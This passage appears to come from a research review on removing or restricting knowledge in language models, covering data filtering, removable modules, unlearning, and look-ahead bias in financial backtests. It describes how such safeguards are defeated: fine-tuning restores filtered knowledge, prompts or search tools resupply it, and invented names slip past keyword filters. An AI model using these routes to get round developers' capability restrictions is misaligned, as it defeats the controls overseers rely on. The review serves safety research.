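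This differs from benign relearning in an unlearned model, where harmless text restores specific facts, but the difference may not matter much in practice. A materials model that learned to optimise a production schedule could get better at some economic tasks without training on any economics text.

### The effect of model size

Filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, as did Maiwald and colleagues. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, found the same for language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn things specific to a subject, which filtering prevents.

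The studies seem to disagree about how model size affects the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore filtered knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share, and they note the contradiction.

Much of the disagreement could come from how the researchers chose the amount of pretraining text. By the rule of thumb, the share is

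$$\frac{6ND_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{6ND_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{pretraining}}},$$

so the size of the model cancels out. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Imagine that a model with ten times as many weights needs twice as much fine-tuning text to recover. In the protein study's design, the share would double. In the medical study's design, the larger model would also have had ten times as much pretraining text, and the share would fall to a fifth. The same behaviour could produce both findings.

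The compute needed to recover filtered knowledge can also rise even as it falls as a share of pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford's largest model had about 30 times as many weights as their smallest and was trained on about 30 times as much text, so pretraining it took nearly 900 times as much compute. Even if the share needed for recovery had been a tenth of the smallest model's, the absolute amount would have been almost 90 times as large.

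The protein study gives good evidence that the share rises up to 650 million weights, but weak evidence that it keeps rising beyond that. On the hardest group of viral proteins, recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million weights and 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ at 650 million. The larger model uses only about four times as many operations per token, so it must have needed at least twice as many tokens. A model with 3 billion weights uses 4.1 times as many operations per token as the 650-million model. If both had needed the same number of tokens, the 3-billion model would have used 17 to 19 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is well within the measured range of 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸. The share may therefore have stopped rising between these two sizes. Each size also had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the differences.

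Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, because they learn more from each step. The larger models did improve faster, but they had so much more to catch up on that they needed more tokens to recover.

In the protein study, the absolute cost of restoring the filtered knowledge, which is what a buyer or thief would have to pay, rose clearly with model size. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. By the same calculation, restoring the knowledge to a model with 300 billion weights would cost about 8,000 dollars if the number of tokens stayed at 1.31 billion, which would deter a hobbyist but not a company. Rathi and Radford raise the opposite possibility, that very large models might learn a forbidden subject from the few examples a filter misses. None of these experiments used models large enough to test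 that.

### Modules that developers can switch off

With filtering, a developer who wants one model trained on a subject and another trained without it has to pretrain twice, and the filtered model still learns from every document the filter misses. Removable modules are an attempt to solve both problems.

Roland and colleagues' version is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They add a small group of extra neurons to each layer for every restricted subject. If $E_1$ is the ordinary part of the layer and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the added modules, the layer's output is

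$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The ordinary part is always on. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module is on and always learns from the text. Switching it off afterwards should remove most of what the model knows about virology.

In the GRAM paper's main experiment on real text, the model's general weights also learned from about half of the restricted batches, chosen at random. This makes the model better at the subject when its module is on, but it also lets some of the knowledge into the rest of the network. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a stricter version, in which the general weights are frozen during training on restricted text.

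For that experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With a subject's module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data. A single training run produced a model that could be switched between 16 combinations of subjects, and switching on several modules together did not reduce performance.

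They also fine-tuned the models on each missing subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a model unlearned after training recovered most of what it had lost. But they used only about half a million tokens, compared with the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test. They acknowledge that a longer run should restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models. They used the same amount of fine-tuning text at every model size, although larger models had more pretraining text. The fine-tuning was therefore smaller relative to pretraining in larger models, which probably explains some of the growing resistance they report.

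GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss, so a score of 1 means nothing is missing. On the restricted subjects, filtering scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology in the training data as ordinary text. GRAM trains all its modules on unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to absorb much of the virology because it already specialises in that subject.

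Training low-rank adapters on top of a filtered model is a simpler alternative to GRAM. The adapters did about as well as GRAM when every document was labeled, but they scored 0.85, the same as filtering, when half the documents were unlabeled. They also generally did worse when several were active at once.

### Biology on pages about other subjects

A filter can leave in some material on a subject even when every label is reasonable, because pages on one subject contain facts about another. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled each article with a single topic and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their weak filter removed only the biology articles. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain a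 lot of biology but also much that a developer would want to keep.

Their own method, selective gradient masking, reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change. For about a tenth of the other articles, the method switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles can update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

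The resulting model contained less knowledge of biology than either filtered model, but more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered one, so it had learned from those articles while picking up less of their biology. It was slightly worse on general subjects than an ordinary model, by about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less compute.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage more directly with small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They deliberately left some Spanish unlabelled, then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict the language equally well:

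$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}.$$

For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, a model that read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens learned as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These results are encouraging, but the models are tiny, and Spanish is far easier to separate from English than biology is from medicine.

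Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and both the strictly filtered model and the one trained with selective gradient masking 92 million. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the last two models needed about two-thirds of that amount. The masked model's resistance to relearning may partly reflect its weaker general performance. In the later stages, it relearned biology at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model that was equally weak on other subjects.

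The advantage of filtering over unlearning varies a lot between studies:

| Study | Weights | What the filter removed | Compared with | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents with biological terms | Circuit breaking and other earlier safeguards | More than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical documents | RMU | 1.5 times |
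| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | RMU | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles | RMU | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology and related articles | RMU | 7 times |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues measured exam accuracy and stopped before their filtered models had caught up, while the others measured loss and continued until the models matched. But Rathi and Radford's two rows come from the same experiment, and the large difference between them suggests that a model needs much less training to relearn a subject when a document filter has left scattered fragments of it in the data.

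Removable modules have so far faced easier tests than filtering has. Roland and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues judged success mainly by loss, and neither group has tested its method with the 10,000 steps of training that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Economic and institutional knowledge, for example, is not self-contained in the way that virology and Lisp largely are.

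## Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Anyone who can write a prompt can put the missing knowledge, or a hint of it, before the question. Researchers call this in-context reintroduction, or ununlearning. Unlike fine-tuning, it requires no training or access to the model's weights, which stay unchanged. It works only while the added text is in the prompt.

Text in the prompt can help in three ways. Suppose developers have tried to keep knowledge of finance out of a materials model, and a user asks it what happens to the price of an existing bond when interest rates rise.

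- **Reminding:** The prompt contains a page on the history of central banks. The page doesn't mention bond prices, but it may bring back suppressed knowledge about them.
- **Stating:** The prompt contains a textbook page that says the price falls.
- **Deriving:** The prompt explains that a bond is a promise to pay 105 dollars in a year, and that buyers will pay whatever sum would grow to 105 dollars at the current interest rate. The model then needs only division. At 5% the price is 105/1.05, or 100 dollars, and at 10% it is 105/1.10, or about 95 dollars.

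Reminding works only if the knowledge is still in the weights, so it should fail on a model that never learned the subject. Stating and deriving can work on any model that reads and reasons well enough.

### Reminders that omit the answer

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of reminding on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. The unlearned model scored 0.09 for familiarity with the books, 77% less than the original Llama-2. They then added either the first few lines of the first book or a summary of the series to the prompt, and tried to keep the summaries free of anything the model would need for its answers. Both raised the unlearned model's score, bringing it closer to the original model's.

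Some of that gain could be copying. The longer summary names Dumbledore, Voldemort and Hogwarts, and the familiarity score rises when the model uses names that are unique to the books. Two other prompts avoid this problem because they contain no facts about the story. One just tells the model that it knows everything about Harry Potter. Both prompts also raised the score, but only modestly. The unlearned model still had a lot of knowledge that a prompt could bring out, since it did about as well as the original on a set of trivia questions.

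Reminders can also fail, as Xu and colleagues found when they gave five examples from the forget set to a model that unlearning had heavily damaged. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a second language model coached an unlearned one through several rounds of dialogue, and the unlearned model recovered part of what it had lost. Because coaching involves explanation, the dialogue may have stated some answers as well as reminding the model of others.

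### Why exact removal does not prevent this

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using forbidden knowledge. They are concerned with developers who want a model to be unable to do something, rather than with people who want their private data deleted. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{X}$ the forbidden knowledge and $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning. Their claim is that some prompt makes the unlearned model respond to questions about $\hat{X}$ much as the original did:

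$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

This is unsurprising if the prompt contains all the answers. The more interesting claim is that a short definition can be enough, because the model still knows the concepts it needs to rebuild the forbidden one.

Their example uses six basic facts about animals, which they call axioms: having ears, having eyes, having a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger. An animal that is big, striped and gallops is a zebra. Now suppose that tigers are the forbidden subject. If $A(c)$ is the set of axioms that a concept $c$ depends on, then

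$$A(\text{tiger}) \subseteq A(\text{cat}) \cup A(\text{zebra}).$$

Every axiom that defines a tiger also applies to some animal that the model is allowed to retain knowledge of. Removing stripes to get rid of tigers would therefore damage the model's understanding of zebras. If a developer removed only the concept of a tiger, the axioms would remain, and a user could restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. The user could even give the animal an invented name to get past a filter that looks for the word "tiger".

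Better unlearning can't fix this, because even a reference model that never saw any text about tigers can follow the definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They also warn that if a model is trained to refuse, its refusals can show malicious users which requests are worth pursuing.

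Other researchers have studied how a model can deduce a forgotten fact from what it still knows. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit, and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can work out the rest. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore sets a stricter standard, called deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $\text{Cl}(S)$ everything that follows from a set of facts $S$ by given rules of logic. A method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ only if

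$$k \notin \text{Cl}(K \setminus U).$$

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tries to achieve this by working backwards from the target to its supporting facts and removing some of them. But a prompt adds facts of its own. If $P$ is the set of facts in the prompt, a deployed model would have to satisfy

$$k \notin \text{Cl}\big((K \setminus U) \cup P\big).$$

A model that had also unlearned the crater would pass the first test but fail the second if a user mentioned the crater. No amount of removal can guarantee the second condition for every prompt $P$, because $P$ might contain $k$ itself.

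### Whether models can reason well enough

*UnUnlearning* makes an argument without testing it in an experiment. It assumes that a model can rebuild a forbidden concept from a description and the parts of the concept it still knows. A model can recognise a tiger this way in one easy step, but applying an unfamiliar body of law takes many steps, and the model could make a mistake at any of them.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a direct test of derivation. Researchers would make a model unlearn a mathematical result and everything that leads to it, then give it basic axioms and ask it to derive the result again. A proof checker such as Lean would verify the proof. The test is meant to show whether models can make discoveries, but it would test Shumailov and colleagues' assumption equally well. It is hard to make sure that the model has lost the result, and if it hasn't, the axioms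 might only help it recall the result. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), for example, unlearned facts came back through other lines of reasoning, and were sometimes easier to recover with questions that combine several facts than with direct ones.

The closest large-scale evidence comes from a test of ordinary models on new material. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. The documents cover subjects such as newly created financial instruments and the legal system of an invented country, with its own precedents. Without the documents, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so what it already knew was rarely enough. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

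These scores are weaker evidence against easy derivation than they look, because the marking is strict. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the response meets all of its criteria, and each task has about 17. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would solve a 17-criterion task only about 17% of the time. The average score is therefore compatible with responses that are mostly right. GPT-5.1 is also about a year old, and current models would probably do better.

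Putting information in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will use it well. Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored information in the documents. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the marking requirements it examined to something in the task or the document, most of them to explicit statements. Even so, twelve methods for helping models learn from the documents gave only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

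CL-bench may also overstate how well a restricted model would do. The tested models were trained on a lot of text about real courts and markets, and could use this background to make sense of invented ones. A model without it would have to learn what a precedent is before it could apply one. A purer test is to show Python examples to a model trained only on text from before 1931, which predates programming languages.

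### Answers on the page

Whether a model can derive an answer matters less if the prompt can just state it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models using 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's biology forget set. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question for each abstract. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract, trivial for a non-expert with it, and answerable by an expert either way. The models took the test twice, once closed-book and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

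| Model | Question alone | Question with the abstract | After fine-tuning, with the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Well above the filtered models | High | High |
| Filtered | Close to chance | Slightly below the unfiltered model | High |
| Filtered, with circuit breaking | Low | Low | High |

Filtering kept the knowledge out of the weights but did almost nothing to stop the models from using it when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered model stayed slightly ahead because it could combine what it read with what it already knew. Adding circuit breaking made the models do badly even when the prompt contained the answer, because it disrupts their processing of text about the forbidden subject.

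When the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, none of the defences worked. The earlier results would suggest this, because fine-tuning easily undoes circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies what filtering had left out. For someone who can do both, the fine-tuning only has to restore the model's ability to use biology information in the prompt, without teaching it any biology.

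The test shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a short passage, but not that it can use the fact in a plan. Each question came with exactly the right abstract, which O'Brien and colleagues compare to having a search tool that always finds the right page and returns nothing misleading or contradictory. The model was also given the possible answers, so it could sometimes succeed just by matching their wording to the abstract.

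Suppose a materials model reads that a public laboratory must invite competing bids for any purchase above 50,000 dollars. It can then report the threshold. To plan a way around the rule, it would have to recognise that two smaller orders might avoid it, find out whether the law treats them as one purchase, and predict whether an auditor would object. The page with the threshold may contain none of this information. A model without knowledge of institutions might not even recognise that it needed to look up anything else.

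However, the filtered models read the abstracts almost as well as the unfiltered model did, even though they were small and had no training in following instructions. A much stronger model could presumably do more with the same abstracts, so these results are a low estimate of what a filtered model can do with a document.

### Models that look up the answer themselves

O'Brien and colleagues chose the passage for the model, but a model with a search tool can find one itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, gave unlearned models access to tools such as web search and document retrieval. Their questions came from RWKU, which covers famous people, and the books part of MUSE, which covers the Harry Potter novels. The scores are for models unlearned with NPO, and they measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. The last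 column shows scores after a second stage of training, which Chen and colleagues designed to stop models from looking up forgotten material.

| Questions and model | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | Unlearned and retrained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
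| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

When both had tools, the unlearned models performed fairly close to the originals. In the first and third rows, the unlearned models with tools did better than the original model did from memory. Unlearning also generally made models use their tools more often on questions about the forgotten subject. This is sensible for a model that doesn't know an answer, but it works against the purpose of the unlearning.

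The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it does. The model earns 1 point for refusing or giving an uninformative reply to a question about the forgotten subject, loses 0.5 for searching for the answer without finding it, and loses 2 for revealing the answer. On other questions, it earns points for correct answers and sensible use of tools, so it can't do well by refusing everything. This training lowered the scores substantially, but in all three rows they stayed above those of the unlearned model without tools.

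The method also depends on the model continuing to decline. Chen and colleagues assume an opponent who controls the prompts and the tools but doesn't retrain the model. Łucki and colleagues easily undid another kind of refusal training, so there is little reason to expect this kind to survive fine-tuning. The method is most useful to a developer who keeps the weights private but can't control which tools its customers connect.

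O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the information without the model, so a model that only repeats what it finds adds little danger. This argument is more reassuring about misuse by people than about what the system itself might do with knowledge of markets or officials, because the system can use a page it finds whether or not a person could have found it too.

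### Whether a model should be able to read about what it has forgotten

O'Brien and colleagues treat a model's inability to use a passage in its prompt as a safeguard, but Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, treat it as a defect. They are concerned with material such as a copyrighted chapter or a person's own records, which a developer may have to remove from the weights but a user can legitimately paste into the prompt.

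In one experiment, two models unlearned 5% of TOFU's invented authors with six methods and were then asked about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using that answer. On Gemma-2B, the drop ranged from 15.5% to 100%. For example, one prompt included the fact that an author had grown up in Karachi. After NPO the model placed her in Tokyo, and after RMU it produced meaningless syllables.

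RMU does so badly because it corrupts the activations for any text on the forgotten subject, including a correct answer in the prompt. NPO lowers the probability of particular answers, which leaves the model better able to use an answer it is given. A sixth method, UNDIAL, trains the model towards adjusted probabilities without penalising the original answers. It damaged this ability the least, but the model could also still produce more of the answers when they weren't in the prompt.

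Peng and colleagues' repair is an extra term in the training loss. Let $q$ be a question about the forgotten material, $c$ a passage that contains the answer, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the model under training. The new loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q,c}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q,c)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid q,c)\big)\right],$$

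where $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the loss of any existing method, including its retain term. The added term is small when the model responds to a question with a passage just as it did before unlearning. It puts no direct pressure on what the model says when the passage is missing. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the term counts.

A language model marked the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average marks before and after adding the new term.

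| Model | Method | No passage: standard | No passage: new term | With passage: standard | With passage: new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B | UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

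The RMU results show that a model can use a fact in its prompt even when it cannot recall it. With the new term, the model could say almost nothing about the authors from memory but could use nearly everything in the prompt. In one example, the prompt explained the parts of an author's name but did not give the full name, and the model put it together correctly. With NPO, the new term also improved answers given without the passage by 0.06. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a model's ability to use facts in the prompt can slightly weaken its forgetting.

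All of these passages were meant to supply the answer. Relevant passages that omit the answer would also be useful to test, because a model trained to behave like the original whenever it sees a relevant passage might also become more likely to give the unlearned answer after seeing one of these. TOFU is also an easier case than a subject like economics, where a passage would draw on many other ideas that the model might have lost.

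A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject therefore has to choose whether the model should be able to understand text about that subject. A model that can't understand text about economics gets no help from a textbook in its prompt, but it may also fail on ordinary work. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports that some unlearned models score almost as well as the original on MMLU, but do much worse on harmless questions when the prompt also contains text related to the forgotten subject. For a materials model, that text could be a price list attached to a data sheet or a safety regulation that mentions fines.

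This inability to read about a topic also lasts only as long as the suppression that causes it. A laboratory that fine-tuned the model on its own records might accidentally restore the model's ability to read about economics. A filtered model, by contrast, can read the price list and the regulation. Its lack of knowledge survives unrelated fine-tuning but doesn't protect against information that someone puts in the prompt.

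O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this when the developer keeps the weights private. The developer could filter a sensitive subject out of the training data, keep documents about it in a separate database, and give access only to trusted users, so that the model could draw on the documents for them alone. Safety would then depend on controlling the database and anything else that can put text in the prompt, including search tools, uploaded files and the users themselves, rather than on the model itself.

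## Experiments on economic and historical knowledge

Most of the experiments so far used biology, medicine or invented authors. There is much less evidence on economics, law and institutions, and researchers gathered most of it for other purposes, such as adding benchmarks for unlearning, testing trading strategies fairly, or seeing what a model trained only on old books could work out on its own.

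### Economics and law as school subjects

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test in an early version of the WMDP paper. They tried to make Zephyr-7B forget a few MMLU subjects while keeping the rest. One trial targeted high-school microeconomics and macroeconomics, another targeted international and professional law, and a third targeted three levels of physics. They chose these subjects because they seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. The forget sets were paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level, with most of the equations and exercises removed.

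Li and colleagues used CUT, the predecessor of RMU. CUT calculates a direction by subtracting the model's activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, whereas RMU draws a direction at random. For each trial, they also tracked the model's knowledge of a closely related subject, which it was supposed to keep.

| Forgotten subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Related subject to keep | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | All of MMLU before | All of MMLU after |
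|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2% | 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% | 36.8% | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Law | 56.7% | 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% | 32.4% | 58.6% | 50.8% |
| Physics | 38.8% | 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% | 33.5% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

After unlearning, the model did about as well as guessing on the forgotten subjects. But it also lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy in jurisprudence and 43% in econometrics, compared with 11% in mathematics.

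Unlearning law also made the model worse at other subjects. The two law subjects make up 1,655 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. If every question counts equally, forgetting them would lower the overall score by about 4 points, but it fell by 7.8. Jurisprudence has only 108 questions and explains about 0.3 points of the difference, so the rest must come from other subjects. The same calculation for economics leaves only about 1 point unexplained. Law may be harder to isolate because legal textbooks are mostly ordinary prose about people and their disputes.

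These results are from 2024, and newer methods would probably do less damage. Li and colleagues tested relearning only for cybersecurity, not for economics or law, and found that fine-tuning on computer-security text restored the model's cybersecurity performance.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) used the same subjects but added a classifier that checks whether each question is about a forgotten subject. If the classifier flags a question, the system scrambles the numerical form of the prompt before the model processes it. The classifier flagged all 628 economics questions and all but 10 of the 1,655 law questions. It wrongly flagged 8 of the 108 jurisprudence questions and none of the 114 econometrics questions.

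This is much more precise than CUT, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the classifier. Exam questions are also easy to recognise. A question about whether to split a steel order between two suppliers also involves economics, but a classifier could easily take it for a question about steel.

### Look-ahead bias in finance

Investors usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which applies it to past data and calculates how much money it would have made. This method is unreliable when a language model makes the decisions, because of a problem called look-ahead bias. A model trained on text up to 2024 may be given the news from a day in 2018 and asked whether to buy Nvidia shares, but its training data already describes how well Nvidia did afterwards. Its profits may come from memory, and it will have no memory of what happens next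 when it trades for real.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025) write in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* that the error measured in a backtest equals the true error minus a leakage term. The test is fair only if this term is zero, which requires that texts in the test be no more or less likely than other texts to be in the training data.

Finance researchers therefore want models that lack certain economic knowledge, but they want to remove much less than the developer of a domain-restricted system would. They want to remove knowledge of what happened to Nvidia's share price, for example, but keep the general knowledge of companies and markets that a model needs to make useful forecasts.

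### Correcting a model's output as it writes

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, leave the large model's weights alone and use two small models to correct its output. They fine-tune one small model, $p$, on the material to forget and the other, $q$, on material to keep. Each model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. If $\ell_P$ is the large model's logits, the corrected logits are

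$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_P + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p),$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$\hat{Q}(x) \propto P(x)\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the next token is the name of a company that was later bought. If $p$ gives the name a probability of 20% and $q$ gives it 1%, the correction divides the large model's probability by 20 before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

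Merchant and Levy tested this on company mergers, using Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and small models with 4 billion. From 294 large American deals, they kept 41 that the large model reliably recalled and the small one mostly didn't. They then told the large model that it was the end of the year before the deal and asked which companies the buyer might acquire. With the correction, it named the real target significantly less often, and its MMLU score barely changed, from 77.9% to 77.6%. The choice of deals favoured the method, because fine-tuning changes a small model most when the facts are new to it.

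They also asked the model to choose airline shares. The small models learned from reports on Southwest and United, with 2014 to 2016 as the years to forget and 2022 to 2024 as the years to keep. This made the model less likely to judge the airlines by their old reputations.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, a backtesting paper from May 2026 by Li, Wang and Ma (2026), does without the extra models. Their method, FinCAD, runs the same model on two prompts. One prompt, $x_{\text{data}}$, contains the financial data for the decision. The other, $x_{\text{memory}}$, leaves out the data and urges the model to recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the two sets of logits:

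$$\hat{\ell} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(x_{\text{data}}) - \alpha\,\ell(x_{\text{memory}}).$$

Here $\alpha$ depends on the company and the date. It is large when the model is more confident about a particular date than it usually is about that company, which suggests that the model has memorized what happened. Steady confidence at every date may just reflect the company's reputation, so FinCAD changes it very little.

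Li, Wang and Ma ran backtests on five very large companies from 2010 to 2020, starting with $100,000 each time. With FinCAD, the model Qwen2.5-14B ended with 45% less money on average than without it. For Nvidia, the final sum fell from about $1,089,000 to $237,000. In 2025, after the model's training data ended, FinCAD hardly changed its results.

The lower profits could come partly from damage to the model's reasoning, so they don't prove that FinCAD removed only memories. The 2025 results provide little evidence on this, because $\alpha$ was usually zero by then, which turns FinCAD off. On general tests with $\alpha$ fixed, the average change ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3 across five models.

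A comparison of rankings is better evidence, because if a backtest measures skill, the models that do well on 2010 to 2020 should also tend to do well in 2025. For eleven models trading a fund that tracks the American stock market, the average rank correlation between the two periods rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD. Hiding company names lowered it to 0.55, and telling the models more firmly to ignore what they knew about the future lowered it to 0.48. The samples are small and include only one year of later data, and Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that their method only partly removes the bias.

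Nobody appears to have tested either method against relearning. An attacker with the weights wouldn't need relearning, because the large model still has all its knowledge and the attacker could run it without the correction.

Both methods would probably also fail to block information from documents in the prompt. In Merchant and Levy's system, the two small models read the same prompt as the large one. If a press release in the prompt names the company to be bought, both small models should give that name a high probability, so $q/p$ would move towards 1 and the correction would shrink. FinCAD deliberately increases the influence of documents in the prompt, because a good trading model should rely on today's news rather than its memory.

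### Training with yearly cutoffs

Researchers can also avoid look-ahead bias by training a model only on text from before a certain date. He et al. made one such model for each cutoff year from 1999 to 2024. To check for leaks, they gave each model a list of three successive American presidents and asked for the next one. No model correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. The models got 67 of 83 answers right for earlier elections, so they could do the task. However, six elections are too few to rule out leaks about other subjects.

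Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each and cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, selected by the date a crawler collected them. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can also leak later knowledge, because people or newer models usually write the examples. Yan and colleagues therefore limited the examples to words from a source document of the right year, plus common function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. As a check, they measured how well each model predicted company headlines. Its predictions got steadily worse for headlines published after its cutoff, as intended.

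They then used 61,290 sets of headlines, each covering one company on one day, and asked the models whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. For each year, they compared the answer of the model from the year before, $s_{\text{old}}$, with that of the 2024 model, $s_{\text{new}}$. To find out whether the newer model's answers helped to predict the next day's return $r$, they estimated

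$$r = a + d + \beta_1 s_{\text{old}} + \beta_2\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ and $d$ allow for differences between companies and between dates, and $\varepsilon$ is the part left unexplained. If knowing the future gave the 2024 model no advantage, $\beta_2$ should be about zero. For the models fine-tuned to follow instructions, an increase of one standard deviation in the difference went with an extra return of 0.264%, far more than chance would explain. Some of this may be better reading rather than memory, because the 2024 model also scored slightly higher on general language tests. Yan and colleagues think better training data is an unlikely explanation, since every model trained on about the same amount of text.

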